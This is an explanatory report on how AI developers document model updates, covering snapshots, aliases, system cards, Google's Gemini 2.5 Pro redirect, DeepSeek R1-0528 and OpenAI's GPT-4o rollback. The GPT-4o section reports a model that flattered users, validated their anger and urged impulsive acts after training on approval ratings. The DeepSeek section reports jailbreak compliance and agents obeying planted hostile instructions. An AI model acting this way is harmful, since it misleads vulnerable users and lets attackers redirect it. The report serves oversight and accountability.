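# What developers disclose when frontier AI models are updated or re-released

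## What changes in a model update and which documents report it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's chatbot. Their developers keep changing them after launch, sometimes within weeks and sometimes without changing the name customers see. The documents developers publish about these changes range from a one-sentence notice on a help page to a safety report of more than a hundred pages. Whether outsiders can find out what an updated model does and how it was tested depends on which document the developer wrote and which version of the model it describes.

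### What a deployed model consists of

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A fixed set of weights is called a snapshot, and developers usually identify it by a date or version number. Any further training produces a new snapshot.

People who use ChatGPT interact with more than the model's weights. The developer begins each conversation with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions in ordinary language about tone, tools and rules. The developer also adds safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of three models from the summer of 2026, describes classifiers that monitor the internal activity of two of the models and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it, scanners that block unsafe output in certain conversations, and automated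 systems that look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. The product also has settings, such as how long a model "thinks" before it answers or which model a router picks for a given question.

Each of these parts can change while the others stay the same, and users often can't tell which one changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a help page with dated entries going back to 2024, includes two examples from early 2026. On January 22, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt. According to the February 4 entry, on January 10 OpenAI shortened thinking time at the two lower settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and mistakenly shortened it at the "Extended" setting too. For 25 days, people who chose "Extended" got less thinking time than before, under the same model name and setting label.

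Some rules are deliberately kept outside the model's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the system message contains the policy on when the model must ask a user to confirm a risky action, partly so that OpenAI can update the policy quickly. Safety-relevant behaviour can therefore change without a new snapshot that would alert anyone to the change.

### Five ways to re-release a model

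The least visible way to update a model is to put new weights behind its existing name. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28, 2026, the menu entry stayed the same, but OpenAI said the answers were easier to read and relied less on bullet points. An alias is a name that the developer can switch to a new version in this way, whereas a dated name stays with one snapshot.

A minor version changes or adds a number after the decimal point, as in the updates from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.1. The number gives little idea of the size of the change. Intervals between versions can be short. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, 2026, eleven weeks after it had released GPT-6 Astra. Customers see a new name, but they can be switched to a new version without choosing it. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing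 conversations with them continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4.

Developers sell variants alongside the main model. Some run the same model with more computation, while others are modified versions of it. OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, used the same underlying model as o3 but thought for longer, and OpenAI referred readers to the o3 system card for its safety details. GPT-5.5 Pro runs GPT-5.5 with extra parallel computation. OpenAI says it treats the main model's results as "strong proxies" for Pro and tests Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risk. GPT-5-Codex, by contrast, was a version of GPT-5 optimized for programming. Names in the ChatGPT menu can also differ from model names. GPT-6 Astra powers the "GPT-6 Pro" option, but readers have to consult OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* to learn this.

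A preview becomes a general release when the developer opens the model to everyone, not just a limited group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview on June 26, and the broader rollout began on July 9. OpenAI wrote a separate system card for the preview, in which it said that testing would continue in the meantime. That testing can lead to changes before the general release, so the preview's card may not apply to the version released.

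Finally, a developer may withdraw a model and later relaunch it, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. The relaunched model might have the same weights and new safeguards, or new weights and the same safeguards. A relaunch differs from a rollback, in which the developer replaces a new snapshot with the previous one. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025 and a smaller model, o4-mini, that June.

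### The documents

The developer writes all the documents described below. Samadi (2026) argues in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that they help outsiders to scrutinise a release but cannot replace an external audit, because the company under scrutiny controls them.

Release notes are short, dated notices for users. They mostly cover what is new, who gets it and how it will feel to use, and they seldom include safety results. Some contain very little detail. OpenAI's note of March 16, 2026, on GPT-5.3 Instant is one sentence about better follow-up tone and fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Its note of November 5, 2024, on GPT-4o mini lists the groups of customers who received an update but not what the update did, so the update counts as undocumented even though OpenAI announced it.

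A changelog is a running list of dated changes, which may be to a model or to a document about it. OpenAI's release notes, taken together, amount to a changelog of models and of how ChatGPT serves them. The changelog at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records edits to the document, not changes in Claude. Between February 6 and 10, 2026, Anthropic made the name of a benchmark more specific, lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6%, and added links to a new risk report.

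A system card is the developer's public report on a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards. It usually comes out with the model, and its readers include researchers, policymakers, journalists and corporate customers. Most of it is test results showing how often the model gives disallowed help, how well it withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to make it break its rules), and whether it has dangerous abilities, for instance in biology or hacking. The developer then measures those abilities against its safety framework, its published rules for testing models and deciding on safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, opens with tests relating to chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. Developers also withhold some information from the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes parts of its account of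 safeguards as a public summary of an internal report, with details left out that could help attackers.

The form descends from the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), published in conference proceedings in 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and shows how well it performs under various conditions and for various groups of people. The paper's two examples covered models that detect smiling faces and toxic comments. The proposal had nine sections, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), and the "Model Details" section already asked for the release date and version. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically, cites a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of a large number of model cards, which found that the evaluation and limitations sections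 were often missing or incomplete.

Meta introduced public system cards in 2022, with an early example explaining how Instagram ranks its feed. It reasoned that a product may contain many models, plus rules and design choices that a card about one model leaves out. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 helped extend the name to frontier models. Developers still use the terms inconsistently. Google DeepMind often uses "model card" for documents with much the same content, and Anthropic lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards".

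An addendum is a separate document that extends an earlier system card to an updated model or a variant. It tends to be shorter than the card because it can refer back to it for whatever has not changed. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4.1, a minor version. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists one addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and another for an update of GPT-6 Luna on October 29, 2026. A developer can also add results to another model's card instead. OpenAI put its launch safety results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna into an appendix of the GPT-6 Astra card on September 22, 2026, and a week later did the same for "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

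Adding such an appendix is one kind of in-place revision, meaning a change that the developer makes to a published card at the same address. Some revisions are trivial and some are not. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected a statement about training data: it had written that it trained the model only on the public training set of a reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, when it had in fact used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. (The scores it reported came from a third set, on which it had not trained.)

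Developers' changelogs differ in how much of the replaced text they show. In the Opus 4.6 changelog, Anthropic quotes a commitment before and after the edit. The earlier version covered "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", while the later one covers only "all future frontier models" that do so. Anthropic's stated reason was to match the wording of its original promise, and readers can compare the two versions to judge that explanation. OpenAI's log for GPT-6 Astra gives more detail about the reasons for changes but less about the text it replaced. In one entry, OpenAI reports corrected scores on a health benchmark after a misconfigured test but doesn't include the old scores. In another, it reports removing a comparison plot "to reduce confusion".

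Legislators have since added other documents, including the transparency report under California's SB 53 and the confidential Model Report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give to the European AI Office.

### Why a safety result belongs to one snapshot

Suppose a company tests snapshot A of a model in March, finds that it refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with fraud, and publishes that figure in a system card. In June the company moves the model's name to snapshot B, which it has trained to sound warmer and hedge less. B would refuse 90 of the same requests, but nobody reruns the test. The card still reports 98, which is correct for snapshot A, but customers can no longer use that snapshot.

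In September the company ships snapshot C. This time it runs the test on both B and C, which score 90 and 88. It reports no significant difference from the previous version, which is also correct. But a customer who read the card in March and comes back in September is now using a model that helps with 12 fraud requests in 100, rather than the 2 the card implied, and no document contains that comparison.

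The numbers are invented, but the June step resembles a real case. In 2025 OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of o4-mini intended to improve the length of the model's responses. It rolled the snapshot back in less than a week because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not say how large the increase was or how many of the flags were justified, so the case is weak evidence about harm, but it is decent evidence that a change aimed at one trait can unintentionally affect another.

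OpenAI states in its recent cards that the scores it shows for older models come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. This is reasonable, since people are using the later versions. The tests also change. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories into one, and it cautions readers against comparing scores across cards. A difference between scores in two cards may therefore reflect a change in the model, the test, or both.

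The tested model can differ from the released one even on launch day. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) notes that OpenAI's card for o1 cautioned that the production model might perform differently from the near-final version it had tested. Results also depend on the test settings. For *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where most usage happens, and its dangerous-capability tests at the highest. It ran the disallowed-content tests with the surrounding safeguards off. These choices are defensible, but each result applies to one snapshot of the model in one configuration.

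### Five questions to ask of any update

1. What changed? A full answer names the part: weights, system prompt, safeguards or settings. "Improved style" describes an effect, and any of the four could have produced it.

2. Which snapshot did the developer test? A date or version label is enough, provided that customers can match it to the model they are using. The August document does this by labelling the GPT-5.6 models "July" and "August".

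3. Which tests did the developer rerun, and against what baseline? The baseline might be the launch version, the latest version or a different model altogether. The August document uses a "June Update" of GPT-5.5 Instant, for which OpenAI's model release notes have no entry, though the company may have announced it elsewhere.

4. When did the document appear relative to deployment? OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on October 27 for an update that the company had deployed on October 3. For those 24 days users had the new behaviour and a short release note.

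5. Do the earlier text and the earlier versions remain available? Anthropic still has the first version of the Opus 4.6 card online, at a separate file address, so anyone can compare the two texts. With models, access often depends on the channel. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and left it for the time being in its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Researchers could therefore go on testing a model that ordinary users had lost.

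## Version names: the Gemini 2.5 Pro redirect and DeepSeek R1-0528

Companies that build software on a language model specify the model by name in every API request. The developer's servers use that name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, to select which weights to run. Naming rules differ between developers, so a customer first has to know the developer's rules to tell whether a model has changed.

### What each kind of name guarantees

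OpenAI's *Backward compatibility*, an older guide for programmers, warns that the same prompt may work differently in two snapshots of GPT-4o. It advises customers to "pin" a version by requesting its dated name, and to run their own tests. The undated name `gpt-4o` is an alias that OpenAI can point to a different snapshot. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer asked for a log of the dates of such changes. Another user, writing from memory, said that OpenAI had moved `gpt-4o` off its May 2024 snapshot about a month after a newer one came out, and complained that it had switched the snapshots behind some audio models without notice.

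Customers also need a dated name to pin a model to one version. In its API reference, OpenAI lists `gpt-5.5` next to a dated name, `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, but lists none next to `gpt-5.6-sol` or `gpt-6-astra`. If none exists, customers can't pin those models, which matters because OpenAI served two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol under one name in the summer of 2026.

In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, such as the Codex and chat editions. Previews may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI may shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. After the shutdown date, the standard API no longer accepts requests for the model, so a program that still calls it fails visibly. Some snapshots remain available for years, such as `gpt-4-0314`, which dates from March 2023 and was offered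 until March 26, 2026. OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT on a separate schedule. It shut GPT-4.5 off in the API in July 2025 but scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for June 27, 2026, with 30 days' notice.

According to Anthropic's model documentation, a dated name such as `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` refers to a fixed snapshot that is the same on every platform that sells it. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests for a retired model fail. In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, though customers still lose access to retired models.

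Google divides its model names into four classes: stable, preview, "latest" and experimental. Its model documentation says that stable models "usually don't change", and that preview models can be used in production and will be deprecated with at least two weeks' notice. Google says it will change the model behind a "latest" name with every new release, after giving two weeks' notice by email. It doesn't promise that experimental models will be stable.

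| Developer | Kind of name | Example | What the customer can assume about the weights | Stated notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshot | `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | Fixed until shutdown | 6 months before retirement |
| OpenAI | Undated alias | `gpt-4o` | Whichever snapshot OpenAI has chosen | 6 months before retirement; no period given for moving the alias |
| OpenAI | Chat alias | `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` | Can change under the name | 3 months before retirement |
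| OpenAI | Preview | `gpt-4o-audio-preview` | Depends on whether the name also has a date | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Dated snapshot | `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | Fixed until retirement | 60 days before retirement |
| Google | Stable | `gemini-3.5-flash` | "Usually" fixed | No period given with the naming rules |
| Google | Preview | `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025` | One preview model; no explicit promise that it stays the same | 2 weeks before deprecation |
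| Google | Latest | `gemini-flash-latest` | Changes with each release | 2 weeks before each change |
| Google | Experimental | `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25` | Nothing | None |

Google wrote its rules in September 2025, a few months after a dispute about what a date in a model's name means.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro redirect

According to the Gemini API changelog, Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, as a free experimental model called `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`. On April 4 it added a paid preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. On May 6, 32 days later, it released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` and began redirecting requests for the 03-25 preview to it.

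Google announced the change on the day it happened. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a post on Google's developer blog, devoted most of the text to better coding and quoted pleased customers. Near the end, he wrote that the March version "now points to the most recent version", that developers needed to take no action, and that Google had updated the model card. Willison (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a note on his blog the same day, said he had rushed out a new release of his own software to support the May name before he reached that sentence. He objected that a name with a clear date in it could suddenly start pointing to a brand new model. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the consumer Gemini app did not signal the change at all.

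The main complaint came from a developer posting as H_Express on Google's forum, in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* (2025). H_Express accepted that previews can change or disappear, but objected to changing the model behind a dated name. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had learned that a date meant a fixed snapshot, and Google's documentation had no separate rule for dated previews. The post asked Google either to restore the March model or to promise that dated names would stay fixed and only names containing "latest" would be redirected.

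Another developer in the same thread posted a response that shows how the swap could break working software. The program had requested the March model, but the response's version field listed the May model. The prompt took up 8,920 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and the whole exchange 17,112, so the model's output was exactly 8,192 tokens, which a poster on a later page of the thread said was the default limit. The May model seems to have used up that limit on thinking, which counted as output, before it could answer. The same poster got a document-search system working again by raising the limit to about 32,000. Elsewhere in the thread, a developer reported that requests had gone from 20 seconds to more than five minutes.

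The version field showed which model had answered, so it is only partly fair to call the redirect "silent", as complainants often did. But developers whose software had worked the day before had little reason to check the field. One user, on a further page of the thread, spent hours looking for a fault in his own code before learning of the redirect. Several weeks later, Google emailed customers that it would discontinue the May preview. The developer who started the thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* then asked what would happen to the March version, which his team believed it was still using.

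The redirect also affected published test results. On another page, H_Express pointed to a public benchmark of how well models recall long works of fiction. The free experimental name, which still led to the March weights, kept its old score of about 90% at 120,000 tokens. The paid March name now led to the May model and scored nearly the same as it. A reader of that chart would have concluded that the paid and free editions of one snapshot differed greatly. H_Express also said that the maintainers of Aider, a coding benchmark, had found a mistake in their published cost figures for the March model but could no longer rerun that model to correct them.

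Some posters blamed the customers. One asked what people had thought "not for production" meant, and another argued that previews routinely move to newer versions without notice. An older page of Google's documentation gives them some support. It places experimental models under the preview terms, excludes them from production use and allows Google to swap one for another without prior notice. But Google charged for the March preview, and researchers can't wait for stable releases if they want to measure the newest models. The preview label gave customers reason to expect that the model might be withdrawn, but less reason to expect a different model to answer under the old date. They also had a precedent for expecting a new name, because in September 2024 Google moved `gemini-1.5-pro-latest` to a new version with its own name, ending in `-002`.

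Access to the March weights then narrowed in stages. *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) includes a developer's check on May 7, which found that the free experimental name still returned the March model. That route closed soon afterward, when Google paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand. The March model appeared to remain available on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. H_Express reported sending the same prompts to several model names, with randomness set as low as the settings allowed, and comparing the text, the token counts and the probabilities the model assigned to its words. The paid March name on Vertex matched the experimental March model and differed completely from the May one. This is one developer's test, but if it is right, Google was still running the March weights while telling Gemini API customers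 that their requests now went to a different model, so the redirect was a choice about which customers would get which model.

### Google's reply and its later practice

Google replied to the thread after eight days, thanking the developers and promising to take their feedback on dated models into account. Some time before mid-June, a product manager for the Gemini API posted a longer reply in *Massive Regression*, a forum thread about a different complaint. The manager wrote that developers needed sufficient warning before any change, "especially on much loved models like 2.5 Pro". The manager also said Google would give early notice of future switches and would publish clear guidelines on endpoint stability (whether a name keeps leading to the same model) when 2.5 Pro became generally available.

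Whether the May model was worse is a separate question, and the evidence is uneven. Most of it consists of complaints from people who were already angry. One poster on the thread said the May model scored lower than the old one on 10 of 12 benchmarks, but nobody there verified this. But Google conceded part of the point. *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a news report on the next preview, quotes Kilpatrick as saying that preview "closes [the] gap on 03-25 regressions". In its announcement of the preview, Google said it had responded to feedback by improving the model's style and structure.

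Google documented the next steps better. It released the new preview, 06-05, on June 5 and gave three weeks' warning in the changelog that it would redirect the May name. On June 17, Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) announced the stable version in *Gemini 2.5*, with "no changes from the 06-05 preview". Customers could therefore tell that test results from that preview still applied, which few release notes make clear. According to Google, requests for both older previews began going to the stable model on June 26. By then, the name `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` had pointed to three models in under three months and had been correct only for the first.

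In September 2025, Google's *Continuing to bring you our latest models* introduced "latest" names for its Flash models, with two weeks' notice by email before each change. This gave customers who want automatic updates a clearly labelled name to use, as H_Express had asked. H_Express had also asked for a promise that dated names would never point to a different model, but the rules don't include one. In practice, Google has come close to keeping dated names fixed. When it withdrew dated previews of 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite in early 2026, it recorded them in the changelog as shut down and, for Flash-Lite, told customers which model to use instead.

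Google has handled undated names differently. On February 26, 2026, it announced in its changelog that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on March 9, eleven days later, although its naming rules promise two weeks' notice for previews. Customers may have been emailed earlier. From March 9, requests for `gemini-3-pro-preview` went to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On October 8, Google deprecated two stable models and began automatically routing `gemini-3.5-flash` to 3.6 Flash and `gemini-3.7-flash` to 3.8 Flash. The changelog has no earlier warning of either change. Google had released 3.7 Flash eight weeks before, at an introductory price advertised through December 31.

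This goes further than the 2025 redirect because it affects stable names, which Google recommends for production. It therefore can't be defended on the grounds that customers had chosen a preview. The version number also specifies a particular model, as a date would, so a developer who writes `gemini-3.7-flash` into a program is not asking for 3.8.

A redirect has the advantage of keeping software running. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a paying customer describes a case without one, in which the model name stopped working and the service returned errors. Google says requests for a retired model typically fail this way on Vertex AI. However, one developer in the 2025 thread preferred an outright failure to hours of debugging why an application was behaving differently. That seems right for anything safety-relevant, because an error stops the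 program before an untested model answers. For a hobby project, the redirect is probably better. Neither policy suits everyone, so Google could let customers choose between them when they set up an account.

Retirement information can also differ between Google's pages. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user found that the Gemini API's page listed no shutdown date, while the Vertex AI page listed October 20, 2026, for what appeared to be the same model.

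### DeepSeek R1-0528: a "minor" upgrade

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases its main models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Its reasoning model R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025. On May 28, DeepSeek published new weights, named R1-0528 after the date. In the model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, DeepSeek described the release as "a minor version upgrade".

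The same card contained a table comparing the two versions. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | What it covers | R1 (January) | R1-0528 (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 70.0 | 87.5 |
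| HMMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 41.7 | 79.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 63.5 | 73.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 49.2 | 57.6 |
| Aider Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 53.3 | 71.6 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 27.8 |

DeepSeek called R1-0528 a minor upgrade, but the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 42% to 79%, which is not minor in any ordinary sense. DeepSeek attributed the gains to more computation and better algorithms in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. It also reported that the new version used more tokens to reason through each AIME question, an average of 23,000 compared with 12,000 before. "Minor" may have meant only that DeepSeek had built the new version on the same underlying model, which would be a sensible way for its engineers to label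 versions. Readers unfamiliar with that practice would have taken the word to describe the size of the improvement.

The card is unusually clear about what changed and by how much, because it gives old and new scores side by side, which OpenAI's release notes seldom do. But DeepSeek reported no safety results for R1-0528, including refusal rates, jailbreak tests, or any assessment of whether better reasoning and coding made the model more useful to an attacker. In September 2025, eight months after releasing the original R1, DeepSeek published safety results for that model in supplementary material to a paper in *Nature*. It rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher with an external risk control system, which people who download the weights don't get.

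Some of the missing information came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published on September 30, 2025, four months after the upgrade, covered R1, R1-0528 and the later V3.1. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by planting hostile instructions in the material they worked on. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American frontier models.

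CAISI called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so it may well be more secure than the January version. If DeepSeek had run the tests, it could have told users about any improvement in May. CAISI is a government body assessing products from a rival country, and its choice of reference models affects the comparison. But that choice alone can't explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%, and other researchers can repeat the tests on the same weights.

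### What open weights preserve

That last possibility is the main thing open weights add. A redirect can't affect a downloaded copy, so anyone who kept R1 and R1-0528 can run both on the same prompts years later. They can also check that two copies are identical by computing a short digital fingerprint of each, which changes if any number in the file changes. If Google had published the weights of the March version of Gemini, the Aider maintainers could have corrected their figures at any time.

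The file fixes only the weights, however. Customers of DeepSeek's own API are in much the same position as Google's. They request an alias, `deepseek-reasoner`, which pointed to R1 in January 2025, to R1-0528 from May, and by December had also pointed to V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp and V3.2. DeepSeek announced these changes, and when it switched to V3.2-Exp it kept V3.1-Terminus available at a temporary address for about two weeks so that customers could compare them. Other companies that host DeepSeek's models may compress the weights to save money or add their own filters, so a model they offer under the same name may not use the original file or behave the same way.

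The weights also don't include an account of risks. Given time and computing power, a researcher can test the model and find that it helps with malicious requests, but can't learn what the developer tested before release, what it found, or which risks it decided to accept. Most users will never run such a test. The permanence of released weights helps researchers, but it also means that a developer who finds a dangerous flaw can't recall the old version after publishing a better one.

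DeepSeek's version names became more regular after R1-0528, though "Terminus" and "Exp" are still unclear. Customers can at least tell from the names of its 2026 releases, V4 and V4.1, which came later. To learn how the two differ, they still need a table comparing old and new results, including safety tests.

### Should a version number measure capability?

One argument that DeepSeek should have called its May release R2 is that busy people read names and skip tables. If a company's rule is to retest its software whenever a supplier ships a major version, its staff can skip the test when a release is called "minor". If version names were tied to capability, people who read only the name would still be warned.

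Software engineers use a convention called semantic versioning, in which the first number rises when an update may break programs that relied on the old version, and the later numbers rise for compatible additions and repairs. This is hard to apply to a language model, which has no fixed list of behaviours for a new version to be compatible with. OpenAI tells customers to expect prompts to work differently between any two snapshots, so on a strict reading every snapshot would need a new first number, and the numbering would not distinguish large changes from small ones.

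Measuring capability instead is difficult because capability has no single scale. R1-0528 gained 37.7 points on one mathematics test and half a point on general knowledge, and lost 2.3 on short factual questions. An average of these changes would depend mostly on which tests were included. Points on different tests aren't equivalent either. A model that starts at 92.9% can gain at most 7.1 points, while one that starts at 8.5% can double its score and still get most questions wrong. The May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro topped a leaderboard for building web applications, but the developers who complained about it were mostly using it for something else.

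A model's capability also depends on how many tokens it is allowed to use. Some of R1-0528's gain probably came from using nearly twice as many tokens per question. A customer who caps the length of responses might get little of the improvement, or might get no usable answer, as happened to the developers who capped Gemini's responses at 8,192 tokens.

The objection is stronger against a single number than against the broader idea of measuring the size of an update. A developer could choose a few tests in advance, set a threshold for each, and call an update major if any result moves past its threshold in either direction. That would let it avoid the word "minor" without adding up unlike things. R1-0528 would have qualified as major on mathematics alone under almost any sensible thresholds. Safety frameworks already use separate thresholds for separate dangers, such as biology and hacking,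 without putting them on a common scale.

The developer picks the tests and thresholds for such a rule, and could pick thresholds that updates rarely cross. The rule also depends on the developer running the tests, and DeepSeek published no safety results for R1-0528 that could be compared with a threshold. Keeping a name attached to one set of weights is much easier for a developer, who doesn't have to define or measure a change in capability. It also lets outsiders test the model when the developer has not.

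## GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant: updates explained after release

People who use ChatGPT rarely choose a model snapshot, so they depend on release notes to learn when OpenAI has changed the default model. Twice in 2025, OpenAI changed the default model's behaviour before publishing its main explanation. In April it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people. In October it published safety results for a GPT-5 update that people had already been using for more than three weeks.

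### The April 2025 update, day by day

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it several times over the following year, sometimes without being able to say how the new version differed. In its note of August 12, 2024, OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the update, but that how to measure and describe such changes was still a research problem. In March 2025, Willison (2025) complained on his blog that the release notes for what sounded like a significant upgrade were one tweet, though OpenAI's help page has a longer entry for that day.

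OpenAI began rolling out the next update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. In Friday's release note, OpenAI said it had improved when GPT-4o saves memories and how it solves science and mathematics problems. OpenAI also said it had made "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI shared no new benchmark results, because the improvements were hard to quantify, and did not yet offer the update through its API.

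Users soon reported that the model praised them absurdly. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised this as a safety concern for people with mental health problems or an emotional dependence on the chatbot.

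OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In a release note dated April 29, OpenAI gave "overly agreeable responses (sycophancy)" as the reason.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, straight after the rollback. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison found the post "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had put anything about the problem on its news site at all. OpenAI did not describe the tests it had run before release until May 2, in *Expanding on what we missed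 with sycophancy* (2025).

### Why OpenAI released it

The second explanation begins with how OpenAI makes these updates. The company first trains the model on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure things such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight OpenAI gives each one affects how the model behaves.

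For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

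Before release, OpenAI ran three kinds of check that bear on what went wrong:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users received the update, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage. They seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

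OpenAI also ran safety tests, but those that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users seeking help to do harm. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Sycophancy is also discouraged by the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of the release process.

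OpenAI then had to choose between favourable test results and a few testers' unease. It relied on the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The A/B test was also badly suited to catching this fault, because thumbs-up ratings had helped both to train the update and to judge it. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether or not its advice is any good.

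All of this is OpenAI's own account. It is candid and gives more detail about training than a typical release note, but it includes no test scores, A/B results or label for the withdrawn snapshot. OpenAI had not offered the update through the API, so outside researchers had little chance to test it systematically during the few days it was live.

### What OpenAI promised, and its later release notes

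In the May 2 post, OpenAI promised to proactively announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates when it announced them. Further down, it wrote only that it would "try" to communicate subtle changes. It said it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. That isn't quite right, because the release note and Altman's post had both mentioned the update. OpenAI also admitted that its release notes lacked enough information, which describes the problem better.

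OpenAI's remaining promises were about testing. It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its offline and A/B tests, and give hands-on testing more weight. In some cases, it would let volunteers try an "alpha" version before launch.

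OpenAI had trouble keeping the first promise. Five weeks later, it rolled back the o4-mini snapshot that had set off its content monitoring. Its model release notes have no entry for that snapshot's deployment, so people who relied on them learned of the update only when OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI also waited 25 days to disclose that it had cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, although two of the three cuts were deliberate.

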